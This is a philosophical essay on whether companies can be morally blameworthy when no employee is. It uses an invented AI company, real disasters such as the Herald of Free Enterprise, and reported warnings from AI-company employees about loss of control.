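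In *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) draw the opposite conclusion from the fact that companies act through agents. They argue that if the people who brought about a company's act are responsible for it, the company has an excuse, and that if none of them is responsible, the company isn't necessarily responsible either. The claim about excuses seems wrong. When a gang leader orders a killing, the gunman's guilt does not excuse the leader. A company differs from a gang leader because it can give orders only through other people. But Pettit can still blame the employee for going along when she could have refused, and the company for the procedures that made her conduct likely, since each controlled its own part. Bhargava and Velasquez are right that a company is not responsible just because none of its employees is,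 since it has to meet the conditions for responsibility itself.

### Blame without feeling

*Blameworthy but Unblamable* (Shoemaker 2019) raises a puzzle about blaming companies. They seem able to do wrong, but when we try to be angry with the company itself, and not with its executives, there seems to be nobody to be angry with. Shoemaker's example is the 2010 explosion of BP's *Deepwater Horizon* rig, which killed eleven workers and caused a major oil spill. People who were angry with BP boycotted BP-branded filling stations, but BP had sold them years before, so the boycott hurt independent owners instead.

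Michael McKenna develops the philosophical version of this worry from the work of P. F. Strawson. On this view, blame is part of something like a conversation. When we resent what someone did, we demand good will from that person, who can understand the demand only if they are capable of such emotions themselves. McKenna thinks this emotional capacity also lets people recognise moral reasons, and he doubts that companies have it.

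Björnsson and Hess reply that a company needs only the functional equivalent of an emotion, meaning a state that plays the same role. On their account, people who feel guilty tend to believe they have done wrong through ill will or a lack of proper regard, keep their attention on the wrong, regret it, accept penalties, compensate the victims and change their ways. They do this at least partly because of the wrong itself, not just to gain an advantage. Northmoor could do the same after a blackout. It could formally find itself at fault, keep the finding on the board's agenda, pay the victims before anyone sued and rewrite its release rules.

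A company's guilt would lack only the feeling, which Björnsson and Hess think has no further function. Consciousness may help people bring together information from different sources, but a company can do that by circulating reports. This does not mean the tears of Northmoor's employees would count as the company's guilt. As LeBar (2019) notes, Björnsson and Hess accept that they must find the relevant capacities in the collective itself, not in its human members.

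Shoemaker accepts that companies can have an equivalent of guilt, but argues that they cannot feel remorse. A remorseful person sees what he did from the victim's point of view and is pained by it. Psychologists have found that sincere remorse is by far the best predictor of whether people forgive, and Shoemaker thinks apologies and compensation matter to victims mainly as signs of it. He argues that when we blame someone angrily we are demanding remorse, so it makes no sense to blame a company in this way.

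As a counterexample, Björnsson asked Shoemaker to suppose that BP admitted its fault, brought in independent experts, repaired what it reasonably could and held regular meetings to consider what it should have done differently, none of it for strategic reasons. Björnsson suggests that this would be enough. Shoemaker answers that these are still only decisions and actions, and that if he wondered whether BP was sincere, there would be nothing further for him to find out.

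That seems too strong. He could find out whether BP would have done the same if nobody had been watching, or whether its managers had privately called the meetings a show. Shoemaker partly concedes the point. He says that if we really want sincerity, a company might supply it through a commitment device, a costly response that starts automatically whenever the company does wrong and that it cannot treat as a business expense. For example, Northmoor might bind itself to give up a year's profits if an independent panel found it at fault. Shoemaker thinks companies would have to do much more than they do now to qualify.

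Even without that concession, Shoemaker leaves companies open to one kind of blame. He distinguishes three types of responsibility, which depend on an agent's character, its judgment and its regard for others. Someone who can weigh reasons is "answerable," because we can ask why she acted as she did and criticise her judgment. Someone who can also see and feel things from another person's point of view is "accountable," and anger makes sense only towards someone who is accountable. Shoemaker thinks companies are answerable but not accountable, so we can protest against what they do, disapprove of it and demand that they change.

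A critic may say this is too weak to count as blame, since we also criticise the judgment of a chess player who loses her queen. But the chess player has harmed nobody, whereas Northmoor's judgment concerned the lives of ten thousand people. On Shoemaker's view, the families of people who died in a blackout could justly condemn Northmoor's decision, but their anger would make sense only if directed at people. He limits his argument to relations between individuals and sets legal responsibility aside, so it does not rule out a criminal conviction.

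### Whether blaming a company has a point

In *The phantom menace of the responsibility deficit*, Hasnas (2017) assumes for the sake of argument that companies can be morally responsible, but argues that we still should not hold them responsible. Hasnas's reasons are that blaming companies achieves nothing desirable that we could not achieve without it, and that it is incompatible with the basic values of a liberal society.

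The claim about usefulness has some force, since courts and regulators can act against Northmoor without blaming it. Pettit answers that individuals often have good excuses, such as not having been told what their work would lead to or fearing for their jobs. If we accept those excuses and also refuse to blame companies, people can incorporate to do profitable harm with little to fear. Bhargava and Velasquez reply that people who set up a company as a shield are to blame for doing so. This answers Pettit about schemers, but not about Northmoor, whose founders meant well. Pettit's other argument covers both cases. If a company can be found at fault, its shareholders have a reason to put checks on its board and managers. Hasnas could respond that a fine would give them the same reason even if it implied no fault.

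A fine without blame puts a price on blackouts, and Northmoor might decide that the price is worth paying. Blaming Northmoor also tells it that it should not have imposed the risk, even if it could afford to. Pettit contrasts holding someone responsible with training a dog. We train a dog with rewards and penalties, but a person who found out that we were managing him this way would resent it. Holding him responsible means appealing to reasons that he can understand and act on. Pettit offers no evidence on the empirical question of whether companies respond better to a fine with blame than to an equally large fine without it.

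Pettit explains blame by its power to regulate behaviour, so part of his case for corporate responsibility would fail if blaming companies regulated nothing. List's conditions don't require blame to be useful, so he could agree with Hasnas that blaming Northmoor was useless and still hold that Northmoor deserved the blame.

The appeal to liberal values raises the question of whether a responsible company should also have the rights of a citizen. *Should corporations have the right to vote* argues that if autonomy, moral judgment and self-control make an agent responsible, and companies have them, then companies should have the vote in a liberal democracy. Most people would reject that conclusion, which gives them a reason to doubt the premises. But a foreign tourist has all three capacities and cannot vote in the country she is visiting, so the right to vote must depend on something else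 as well. Pettit calls companies persons only in the sense that they can speak for themselves and make commitments, and he says this does not give them the moral status of a human being.

### When AI systems do the work

Acme, Björnsson and Hess's example company, relies on its staff, committees and consultants to work out whether it is living up to its moral commitments. A company that gave this work to AI systems might lose its grasp of moral matters. In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, an article for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Storrs-Fox considers groups with both human and AI members. He wrote it after the 2024 report on Britain's infected blood scandal, in which the National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products. He thinks the individuals involved in the scandal may each bear only a small share of the blame, while the British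 state is fully culpable.

Storrs-Fox, too, holds that an agent is culpable only if it has some grasp of moral matters. A company can grasp such matters through its people, but many philosophers deny that current or near-future AI systems can grasp them. If that is right, a future Boeing that used AI systems as engineers, managers and safety inspectors would still have a moral grasp as long as some people worked there. But Storrs-Fox argues that an agent is culpable for a particular act only if it could apply its moral grasp to that act. The people would therefore need to play an appropriate role in bringing the act about, and a mixed group whose people played no such role might not be culpable, however badly it behaved.

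He does not specify which places those are. Suppose AI systems test Northmoor's products, secure them and approve their release, while people run the payroll and the canteen. The people understand that it is wrong to endanger the public, but their understanding cannot affect a release. It would help to add an employee who receives the findings in a form she can follow, has time to think about them and can stop the sale, but adding one who clicks "approve" three hundred times a day would hardly help.

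The answer is less clear if Northmoor's board decides which dangers are acceptable and leaves an AI system to apply its rules. The directors then use their moral understanding to judge releases in general, but not any particular release. Ordinary companies often work this way too, when a clerk applies a policy without considering whether it is right. But the clerk might notice that a case was monstrous and refuse to continue, while the AI system, on Storrs-Fox's assumption, could not notice this.

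Storrs-Fox argues that blaming the human members as a separate group agent will often not avoid the problem, because they will often not form one. The left-handed employees of a university are not a group agent, because they have no goals or procedures apart from those they share with everyone else. They would not become one if AI systems replaced all the right-handed staff. For the same reason, he would like AI systems to act, as far as possible, only as members of mixed groups, so that the group can answer for what they do.

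The argument depends on the claim that AI systems have no moral grasp, which some defenders of corporate responsibility will find hard to maintain. List sees no reason in principle why a sophisticated robot could not meet his conditions. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), he argues that an AI system has free will if the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as an agent that chooses between alternatives and controls what it does. This does not show that such a system would understand right and wrong. But if a functional equivalent of moral understanding is enough for a company, it is hard to see why it would not be enough for an AI system. Anyone who accepts Björnsson and Hess's approach therefore has less reason to think that humans must fill the right places.

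Bhargava and Velasquez reject arguments that infer the responsibility of AI systems from that of companies, because a company consists of agents and an AI system does not. That difference matters here only if a company gets its moral understanding from its human members, as Storrs-Fox believes. If he is right, a company could avoid blame for its releases by removing people from the release process. But people would have made that decision, and they could have seen what was wrong with it. Northmoor could then be to blame for giving up its ability to judge its releases, much as a driver can be to blame for getting too drunk to notice a red light.

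## How a company can be at fault when no employee is

On 6 March 1987 the *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with her bow doors open and capsized shortly afterwards. The accident killed 193 people, according to the British government's record, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*. Mr Justice Sheen, who led the official inquiry, concluded that the operating company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. His inquiry also found that no single person at the company had responsibility for safety, according to *Legislating the Criminal Code* (1996), a report by the Law Commission, which proposes law reforms for England and Wales.

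An inquest jury returned verdicts of unlawful killing in 187 cases, and in June 1989 prosecutors charged the company and seven individuals with manslaughter. The trial collapsed in October 1990. The Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses* reported that the judge, Sir Michael Turner, found too little evidence against the company and five of the individuals, including the captain. Prosecutors then dropped the charges against the other two, the chief officer and an assistant bosun.

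Turner accepted that a company could commit manslaughter, but only if someone senior enough to count as its embodiment was personally guilty. He refused to combine the faults of several people when none of them was guilty alone. To convict any of the senior people, the prosecution had to show that the risk of sailing with open doors would have been obvious to a reasonably prudent person in the same position. Current and former ships' masters from the company testified that the risk had never occurred to them. Witnesses from other shipping lines described their own ships' precautions but did not say that the company's system was obviously dangerous.

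The law's demand for a guilty individual was the main obstacle to conviction, but not the only one. The Law Commission thought the same evidence would have caused difficulties even if the court could have combined different people's faults. The acquittals also did not show that the individuals were blameless, since manslaughter required much more than ordinary carelessness and Sheen had held that everyone involved in management shared responsibility. The *Herald* case is therefore better evidence that individual blame can fall short of manslaughter than that it can be entirely absent.

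### The shortfall argument

Pettit's argument for blaming companies in such cases runs roughly as follows:

1. A company can cause serious harm through failings that seem to call for blame.
2. Its members may have full or partial excuses, so the blame they can fairly bear may be less than the harm seems to call for.
3. If we blame only individuals, nobody answers for the rest, and people can profit by organising themselves so that nobody will.
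4. The company is itself an agent that meets the conditions for moral responsibility.
5. So we should blame the company, as well as any members who are at fault.

Pettit describes three excuses that members may have. They may not have known, or had any good way of knowing, what their work would lead to. They may have reasonably believed they would make no difference. Or they may have acted under pressure from others.

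Ignorance is the easiest excuse to imagine at an AI company. Suppose one Northmoor engineer lets the system install its own software updates so that customers don't have to wait for a technician. Another engineer lets it send commands to substations that it previously only monitored. Each change is safe by itself, but together they allow a faulty update to cut off a region's power. If neither engineer had reason to know about the other's work, both have a good excuse.

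The ferry masters' testimony raises a harder case, in which a whole workforce fails to notice the same problem. If we judge each employee by what her colleagues would have noticed, she becomes easier to excuse as the company's habits get worse. It seems fairer to judge her by what careful people elsewhere in the industry would have noticed. Some employees would then lose their excuse, but a junior employee who has worked nowhere else might keep hers.

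One of two hundred engineers training a system she thinks is too dangerous might have the excuse that she makes no difference. If she resigned, the company would replace her within a week and release the system on the same day as it would have anyway. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, use a test of causation that makes this excuse look weak. On their test, an action is a cause of an outcome if it is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Suppose a committee of five votes unanimously for a release, and three votes are enough to approve it. No member could have stopped the release by changing her own vote, but each vote is a necessary part of some set of three, so on this test all five members caused the release.

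Braham and van Hees also require that a responsible person could have avoided contributing to the outcome, but she need not have been able to prevent it. The engineer could have refused to work on the system, so she is not cleared of responsibility just because somebody else would have done the work. She might still deserve less blame than someone whose resignation would have stopped the project, since resigning would require a great sacrifice from her and protect nobody.

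Pressure might excuse a tester whose right to remain in the country depends on her job, and whose manager threatens to fire her unless she approves a system by midnight. Braham and van Hees give the example of a bank teller who could stop a robbery only by seriously risking his life, and who is therefore not responsible for it. Losing a visa is less serious than risking death, so the tester's excuse is probably only partial. The manager who threatened her also takes on some of the blame. There is a shortfall only if he has an excuse too, perhaps because the board set an impossible deadline without knowing how much testing remained.

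When everyone acts in good faith, ignorance matters more than the other two excuses. People who say they made no difference or had no choice usually suspected that something was wrong, whereas the two engineers who made the separate changes suspected nothing.

### Organising to escape blame

Pettit warned that people could incorporate in order to do harm without blame. An existing company can get much the same result by rearranging its departments. One commentator quoted by the Law Commission pointed out that, under the rule Turner applied, companies with more diffuse structures could avoid liability more easily. Other critics said that shrewd and unscrupulous managers had an interest in decentralising safety work. They cited a study of companies that sent their safety research to contract laboratories, which could then take responsibility for any drop in standards caused by price competition.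 By 1996 English prosecutors had apparently brought only four manslaughter cases against companies. They had won one, against a one-man company whose managing director was also guilty.

Northmoor could similarly send each component of its system to whichever outside laboratory would test it most cheaply, so that nobody tested the whole system. A manager who did this to avoid blame would be culpable herself, but one who did it to save money, and never thought about blame, might be much less culpable for creating the same gaps in knowledge.

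The danger of such arrangements is a good reason not to make a company's legal liability depend on finding a guilty individual. It is a weaker reason to think companies deserve blame, because strict liability would also make the arrangements less profitable.

### Whom an outsider could blame

Suppose Northmoor's system fails, and a man dies at home when his ventilator loses power. His daughter wants to know who is to blame. If the release committee voted separately on danger, safeguards and monitoring, each member can truthfully tell her that he thought the system should not go on sale. Pettit concludes that in a case like this no member is responsible for the decision, so she can blame only the company.

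An individualist can object that a member's responsibility depends on how well he assessed the reasons for and against the release, which a list of yes and no votes does not show. Opposing the release does not excuse a member who carelessly misjudged one of the conditions that led to it.

The committee's own rule strengthens the objection. If the release was a mistake by that rule, at least one of the three conditions was not met, though at least two of the three members voted that it was. If the safeguards did not hold, for example, the head of security judged them correctly and the heads of testing and operations did not. Those two can share responsibility for the false finding, even though both opposed the release on other grounds. If none of the conditions was met, each member cast two mistaken votes and might bear a third of the responsibility. The shares could also be unequal, for example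 if one member skimmed a report that another read carefully but misunderstood.

This is a good answer to the claim that the voting puzzle excuses everybody. The daughter may still find nobody to blame, because members can reason carefully from a misleading report to a false conclusion. But then their excuse is ignorance, not how the committee combined their votes.

The rule could also be at fault. Suppose all three conditions were met, but the rule did not require anyone to check that the testers had examined the version on sale. Every vote in favour would then have been correct. The daughter might learn that a careful team wrote the rule years ago for a product that had only one version. The original Northmoor case resembles this case more than the voting puzzle.

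### How often nobody is responsible

A responsibility void is an outcome for which no individual is responsible. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, called conclusions like Pettit's "too quick", and they argued in 2011 that voids are unlikely in committees. They discuss two ways a void might occur.

One kind of void depends on a moral rule against voting dishonestly. Braham and van Hees think it would be reasonable for members of the release committee to vote tactically to block the sale, so a member who voted honestly had an alternative and is not free of responsibility. Duijf and Van De Putte note in *The problem of no hands* that this argument against voids assumes that dishonest voting is morally permissible.

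That assumption is doubtful in a safety committee, because engineers may later rely on a finding that the members knew to be false. But a member who can foresee the result of the votes has an alternative to lying. She can tell her colleagues that they are about to release a system they all oppose, and ask for a delay. If she says nothing, voting honestly does little to excuse her.

The other kind of void arises when everyone involved has a justified but false belief and so gives zero probability to a possibility that turns out to matter. Braham and van Hees consider this too peculiar to worry about in committees, and people do seldom regard a mistake as completely impossible. Northmoor's security engineer, if asked, might have put the chance that the testers had used an earlier version at one in a thousand. She could have reduced that chance by opening their document, and on a strict reading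 of the theory that may be enough to make her responsible.

An engineer is not culpable just because she failed to investigate a one-in-a-thousand possibility. She would never finish her work if she investigated every such possibility, so we need to know whether a reasonable person would have investigated this one. Braham and van Hees leave that question out of their model by assuming that every alternative open to a person is reasonable. Responsibility voids, cases where no one is responsible for an outcome, are rare on their account partly because it takes so little to be responsible.

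They also concede that their arguments are not very convincing outside committees. Their counterexample is two friends who agree to meet but forget to say where. Two places are equally likely, and each friend picks a different one, so they miss each other. Neither is responsible, because neither had a choice that made this less likely. Northmoor's testers and security engineers also failed to coordinate, and they took no vote.

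Braham and van Hees proved that when several people share power, a group's decision procedure must allow either responsibility voids or what they call fragmentation, in which the people responsible for an outcome are not all responsible for the same features of it. A procedure that avoids both must have a dictator, meaning one person who can bring about any possible outcome whatever the others do.

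They illustrate fragmentation with a committee that has to hire Ben, Alice or Charlie. Ben and Alice work in the same field, and Ben and Charlie are men. The chairman breaks a tied vote in favour of Ben. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for hiring someone in that field, but not for hiring a man. The member who voted for Charlie is responsible for hiring a man, but not for the choice of field. Only the chairman is responsible for every feature of the result.

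Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmentation than voids. At Northmoor, fragmentation might make one person responsible for an obscure document, another for failing to ask a question and a third for the sale. The daughter would have several people to blame, each for something much smaller than her father's death. Braham and van Hees mention the *Herald* disaster as a case in which a void would let culpable managers escape. But if the managers were culpable, the problem was a failure to hold them responsible, not a void.

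### What has to be true of the company

Even if no individual did anything wrong on the *Herald*, it would not follow that the company was to blame. An individualist can compare the disaster to the blameless stampede, as List himself points out. The collectivist needs an independent reason to treat the ferry company differently. Pettit's argument supplies one with the premise that the company meets the conditions for responsibility. A shortfall in individual responsibility gives us a reason to ask whether that premise is true, but very little reason to believe it.

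Unlike the pedestrians, Northmoor has a procedure for judging releases and the power to delay them, and its files contain the document that would have revealed the mistake. It also differs from the two friends who missed each other, because coordinating people's work is a large part of what a company does. Northmoor chose how its teams would exchange information and could have chosen differently.

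An individualist might instead try to remove the shortfall by expecting more of each employee. List suggests that shortfalls may occur only where our standards for individuals lack moral harmony. Standards are harmonious if people who all meet them are guaranteed to produce the morally best result available to them. Northmoor's staff all behaved reasonably and still produced a dangerous system, so the standards we judged them by are not harmonious. We could add a duty for every engineer to confirm which version her colleagues had tested.

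That particular duty would be easy to fulfil, and perhaps some engineers already have it. But preventing every mistake of this kind would require everyone to check everyone else's work, which is impossible in a large company. Companies divide up work so that employees can rely on each other. As long as this reliance is reasonable, careful people will sometimes produce a bad result together.

### No individual fault, or too little

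Real cases usually involve some individual fault. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024) discusses two that other philosophers have raised, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and the crash of an aeroplane on Mount Erebus in Antarctica. In both, individuals were responsible for what happened, but on leading theories their joint responsibility did not cover all the harm. The *Herald* seems to belong with these cases. For no individual to be at fault, everyone who contributed would need a full excuse, including the people who designed the procedures, set the deadlines and decided how many staff to hire. That must be very unusual in a company with thousands of employees. Northmoor has no culpable employees because it is an invented case in which all of them are given excuses.

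A partial shortfall is more common but harder to interpret, because the size of a harm is a poor guide to how much fault lies behind it. Feinberg's unlucky drunk driver was no more at fault than the drunk drivers who got home safely. A tired technician who mistypes one digit might cause a thousand deaths and deserve only mild criticism, and it would not follow that her employer deserved the rest of the blame. That inference seems to assume that a harm calls for a fixed amount of blame, so that whatever individuals do not bear must belong to someone else.

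A collectivist does better to identify something the company itself did wrong. *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility* (Piovarchy, 2023) describes a company that pollutes the groundwater of villagers in the Amazon, and whose rules prevent it from counting environmental damage as a reason to give up profits. On the usual theories, its inability to consider the damage might excuse it. Piovarchy argues that the company is still blameworthy, because its conduct expresses the judgment that harming the villagers is no reason to stop. We can criticise the company for that judgment without first working out how much blame its employees deserve.

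Northmoor is less callous than that, since its committee did treat danger to the public as a reason to withhold a product. It can be criticized more specifically for giving nobody the job of checking that its two teams had worked on the same system. If one of the testers had also been careless, she would deserve some blame, but Northmoor would still have sold the system without that check.

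## When good faith fails to excuse employees and executives

Individualists suspect that a closer look at almost any real corporate disaster would reveal people who should have done better, however sincere they were.

### Four ways of answering for what a company does

A person can contribute to a company's act in at least four ways. She can enact it, by carrying out the decision or by failing to block it when she could have (Pettit calls such a member an enactor). She can authorise it, by giving a required approval. She can design the procedures that led to it. Or she can keep working there without protest while others decide how to use her work. One person often does several of these things, but each involves different mistakes and so allows different excuses.

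A researcher who trains Northmoor's system mostly enacts the company's decisions. She answers for how carefully she does her own task, and for carrying on if she realises that the product is dangerous. The safety lead, who heads the testing team, also authorises releases, because the release committee relies on his signature. The chief executive rarely works on the product herself. She decides who reports to whom, how long testing may take and whether anyone gets a bonus for delaying a launch, so her mistakes are mostly in how she designs the organisation. A director helps to appoint her and approves her budget, and his easiest mistake is to attend meetings without asking questions.

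Ludwig (2019), in *From Individual to Collective Responsibility*, rejects the idea of group agents but divides up individual responsibility in much the same way. He holds that people answer for what they control in their roles, and that when one person fails in her role, she sometimes bears all the blame and her colleagues none. In other cases the blame extends to those who carried out a decision they recognised as careless, neglected to supervise, or gave the job to the wrong person. So if Northmoor's safety lead had falsified a result, the committee would be blameless unless it had reason to doubt him. The chief executive would share the blame if she had appointed him knowing that he had falsified results before.

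### Ignorance that is itself a fault

Ignorance excuses people only if they are not to blame for being ignorant. In 1983 the philosopher Holly Smith analysed culpable ignorance as a pair of acts, in which someone first passes up a chance to learn something and then does harm because she hasn't learned it. Smith's example is a doctor who neglects his medical journals and then damages a premature baby's sight by giving it too much oxygen, which the journals had warned against. He is doing his best with what he knows when he treats the baby, but he is at fault for not having read the journals.

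The philosopher Gideon Rosen argued in 2004 for a much more lenient view. The doctor may not have realised that he ought to be reading journals, and then we have to ask whether he was to blame for that. Rosen thought the search for an original fault could end only with somebody doing what he knew at the time to be wrong, and that we can seldom be confident of having found such a moment. If so, most sincere people have an excuse. This seems too lenient towards professionals, because a doctor who has never wondered whether he should keep up with medicine, or a safety lead who has never wondered what his tests leave out, has failed at something he took on with the job.

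Peter French used Hamlet to illustrate a failure to check. Hamlet stabs someone through a curtain, believing it is the king, and kills the harmless Polonius. Garrett concludes in *Unredistributable Corporate Moral Responsibility* that Hamlet should have recognised he could not be sure who was there. Hamlet did not intend to kill an innocent man, but by failing to look he showed that he was willing to.

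Most people in a company trust a colleague who says he has checked something. In March 1974 a DC-10 airliner crashed near Paris because of a defective door. The manufacturer, McDonnell-Douglas, had known about the defect, and its records bore three inspectors' stamps falsely certifying that the doors on that plane had been modified. Two of the inspectors later denied having used their stamps for this. Garrett reasons that either the inspectors were lying or their superiors approved the plane without checking. He thinks the second is likely because the buyer, Turkish Airlines, wanted its planes in operation within twelve weeks, although introducing a wide-bodied jet normally took about two years.

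A manager who saw those stamps would still have had reason to question the sign-off, since he knew how serious the defect was and how little time the schedule allowed. Trust is a poor excuse for someone who knows that the person he trusts was in no position to do the job. Northmoor's security team had no such warning. But if the testers' summary had given a version number, the release committee would have been careless to miss the mismatch, because comparing two numbers takes a few seconds.

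### Taking part without making a difference

An engineer who trains a system she believes is too dangerous cannot plead ignorance, but she may say that resigning would have changed nothing. Braham and van Hees answered that she can still be one of the causes of the harm. In *Complicity* (2000), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argued instead that she is accountable for what a group does because she intends to do her part in it, whether or not her part made a difference. His best-known example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945. So many aircraft took part that hardly any crewman could have changed the outcome by staying at home, but each set out to do his part in the raid.

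This explains why "they would only have replaced me" sounds like a weak excuse from somebody who went on doing the work. It could also spread accountability very widely, since even a cook in Northmoor's canteen intends to do her part in running the company. But Kutz does not hold that everyone who takes part deserves the same response. It matters how closely a person's intended part is connected with the harmful act, and the engineer who intends to help produce the system is more closely connected with it than the cook who intends to provide lunch.

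Collectivists can accept all of this, because a person who is complicit must be complicit in some wrong. In the original Northmoor case nobody's own conduct was wrong, so if the staff were complicit, the wrong must lie in what they did together. An individualist will say that this involves only the employees acting together, not a further agent. But the employees had no shared intention to endanger anyone, and the only plan they all took part in was the company's.

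### Blame that divides without remainder

Ludwig's factor model denies that a company can have any blame of its own. According to the model, any claim that a group is morally responsible must resolve into claims about its members' responsibility, "with none left over for the group per se." This rules out the conclusion of the shortfall argument, that a company can bear blame which its members do not. Ludwig's direct argument for the model goes roughly like this:

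1. Holding a group responsible has moral force only if it can change how the group behaves.
2. A group changes its behaviour only if its members change theirs.
3. If the group's responsibility implies nothing about its members' responsibility, it puts no moral pressure on them to change.
4. So responsibility that stays with the group is idle.

Ludwig thinks that dividing the blame equally gives absurd results. Suppose ten men beat another man to death, each striking equally hard. If each bore a tenth of the blame, they could reduce their shares by recruiting more attackers, and with a million attackers nobody would bear a significant amount. Ludwig concludes that each man is as much to blame as if he had killed the victim alone, even if nine men would have been enough. Each intends to bring about the death and relies on the others to do their part, much as a lone killer relies on his gun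 to fire.

Ludwig extends this to harm that nobody wants. Ten men filling an aquarium tank with buckets of water will earn a bonus if they finish by noon. They notice that a toddler has fallen in but keep pouring. Each is fully to blame for the drowning. By contrast, if twenty bystanders each take $1,000 from an overturned armoured car, each is to blame for only $1,000, because the total loss is the sum of twenty separate thefts.

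Deaths in a blackout are more like the drowning than the thefts. If two hundred Northmoor engineers all foresaw the catastrophe and carried on, Ludwig would hold each of them responsible for all of it, so there would be no shortfall in responsibility. He also holds people responsible for harm they should have foreseen, so culpable ignorance would not excuse the engineers.

But every man at the aquarium can see the child. Northmoor is more like an aquarium where one worker sees the child but doesn't know that anyone is pouring, while the others pour through a hole in a wall. If nobody at Northmoor should have known better, Ludwig cannot blame any of them, and he must say that Northmoor is not to blame either. Apart from brief remarks about roles, he also does not discuss how hierarchy and delegation affect the division of blame, and Northmoor's mistake arose from how it divided its work.

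Collectivists can also resist the third step of the direct argument. Suppose Northmoor's entire board resigns after a blackout and new directors take over. None of them is to blame for the blackout, but a finding that Northmoor was at fault gives them a moral reason to act, because they now run the company that did wrong. Ludwig could reply that the continuing danger would give them a reason to fix the procedures anyway, but the finding also gives them a reason to apologise on Northmoor's behalf, which the danger would not.

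### Looking after the company

Another individualist strategy is to expect more of people when they act as part of a group. An employee can do far more harm through a company than she could alone, and can more easily do it by accident because she sees only part of the work. She therefore has to ask more questions than she would alone, and raise doubts she might otherwise keep to herself. People with the knowledge and authority to shape the company's procedures have a further duty, often called caretaker responsibility. A farmer who keeps a bull has to maintain the fence, because the bull will not look out for passers-by. On this view, a company is similarly poor at taking moral care, so its senior people have to build that care into its rules.

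This seriously challenges the claim that nobody at Northmoor was at fault. Suppose two teams work on different versions in one release out of every thousand. An engineer working on a single release could reasonably ignore that possibility. But someone who writes the rules for a hundred releases faces a chance of nearly 10 per cent that it will happen at least once, and she can prevent it by adding a line to a form. She may be at fault for overlooking it, even though the engineer was entitled to. A few people can make sure that somebody checks the points where one team depends on another, without everyone having to check everyone else's work.

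If Northmoor's founders wrote the release rule when the product had only one version, they did nothing wrong. Whoever was responsible for revising the rule later would be at fault. If nobody had that responsibility, the chief executive would be at fault for not assigning it.

Collectivists can accept caretaker responsibility and still deny that it removes every shortfall. A caretaker has to do only what we can reasonably expect of her. Northmoor's chief executive might hire a competent outside firm to review all the old rules, and the firm might excusably miss the problem. She would then have met her duty, but the rule would still be defective. The comparison with a bull also assumes that the company cannot judge its own conduct. If it can, it is more like an apprentice. His supervisor may be to blame for training him badly, but that need not reduce his own blame for what he did.

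Defenders of caretaker responsibility also worry that blaming a company will unfairly implicate staff who resisted, such as an engineer who spent months warning the board and lost a promotion for it. But Held pointed out that blame for an organised group does not automatically pass to each member, and the engineer might herself say that her company was at fault.

### A weakness that colleagues share

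In 1989, Garrett accepted that companies are moral agents in a secondary sense, but denied that any of their responsibility is "unredistributable", meaning impossible to reassign to individuals even in principle. He reconsidered two cases that other philosophers had used to argue that unredistributable responsibility exists.

Patricia Werhane cited the American telephone company AT&T, which before 1973 steered women into low-paid jobs. Its recruiting brochures, for instance, referred to telephone operators only as female. Werhane thought that a policy like this could emerge from thousands of small contributions, none of them blameworthy. Garrett replies that people who inherit a bad practice are responsible for refusing to challenge it as its conflict with accepted moral standards becomes more obvious. Garrett also disputes French's account of the DC-10 crash, which blamed lax inspection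 procedures more than the inspectors. Garrett argues that individuals establish such procedures and pass them on, and that we likewise blame a man who lives by a bad code of conduct rather than the code itself.

Garrett uses Aristotle's concept of akrasia, or acting against one's better judgment, to explain why nobody seems to be to blame. Managers who want success and their colleagues' respect stop discussing the moral limits on a project. They develop a shared rationale that eases their consciences, and because they behave well at home, they don't think of themselves as bad people. None of them is vicious, and each might do little harm alone, but they can do more harm when a company combines their weaknesses with modern technology.

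This account of good faith is uncomfortable because people in such a team could honestly say they believed in what they were doing. It also meets Rosen's demand for a moment at which someone knew better. If a safety lead once thought of asking for another month of testing but dropped the idea because nobody else was asking, his later confidence in the product is a poor excuse.

Garrett is probably right about McDonnell-Douglas, where people knew about the door, but Northmoor is harder for him to explain because nobody there had misgivings to suppress. He concludes that a company's knowledge cannot exceed that of its individuals "taken collectively", and that the company therefore cannot incur blame that individuals do not also incur. But Northmoor's employees collectively knew enough to foresee the danger, though no single employee did. We cannot blame the head of security when foreseeing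 the danger required combining her knowledge with the testers'.

### Employees who warn of the danger themselves

Some people who build AI systems openly call the work dangerous. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, a November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, quotes "current and former employees" of the company warning of a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress in AI would lead to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term." The passage does not identify the employees or where they wrote this, so it is evidence that some people at OpenAI had this fear, but not of how many or how senior they were.

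Better evidence on those points comes from *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, though it does not contain the sentence that the Attorney General quotes. The signatories see "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni put the number of signatories from OpenAI at 394. Saunders (2024) had already attached to his US Senate testimony an earlier letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned of loss of control and even human extinction.

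The ferry masters in the *Herald* case testified that the risk of sailing with open doors had never occurred to them. Nobody who signed these statements could say that about the risk of losing control of AI. But a researcher can know that AI systems might escape human control without knowing that a particular experiment has a flaw in its safeguards. She may still have an excuse for not knowing about the flaw, but her general fear makes that excuse harder to establish, because someone who thinks a loss of control would be catastrophic has more reason than most people to ask how her own company contains its systems.

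Whether signing counts as conscientious dissent depends on what else the signatory could do. The July statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI development, but it does not ask any employer to cancel a project. For a junior researcher, signing may be one of the few ways to have any influence, and she may worry about the consequences. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signatory list from 28 July, includes 267 anonymous signatories out of 1,134.

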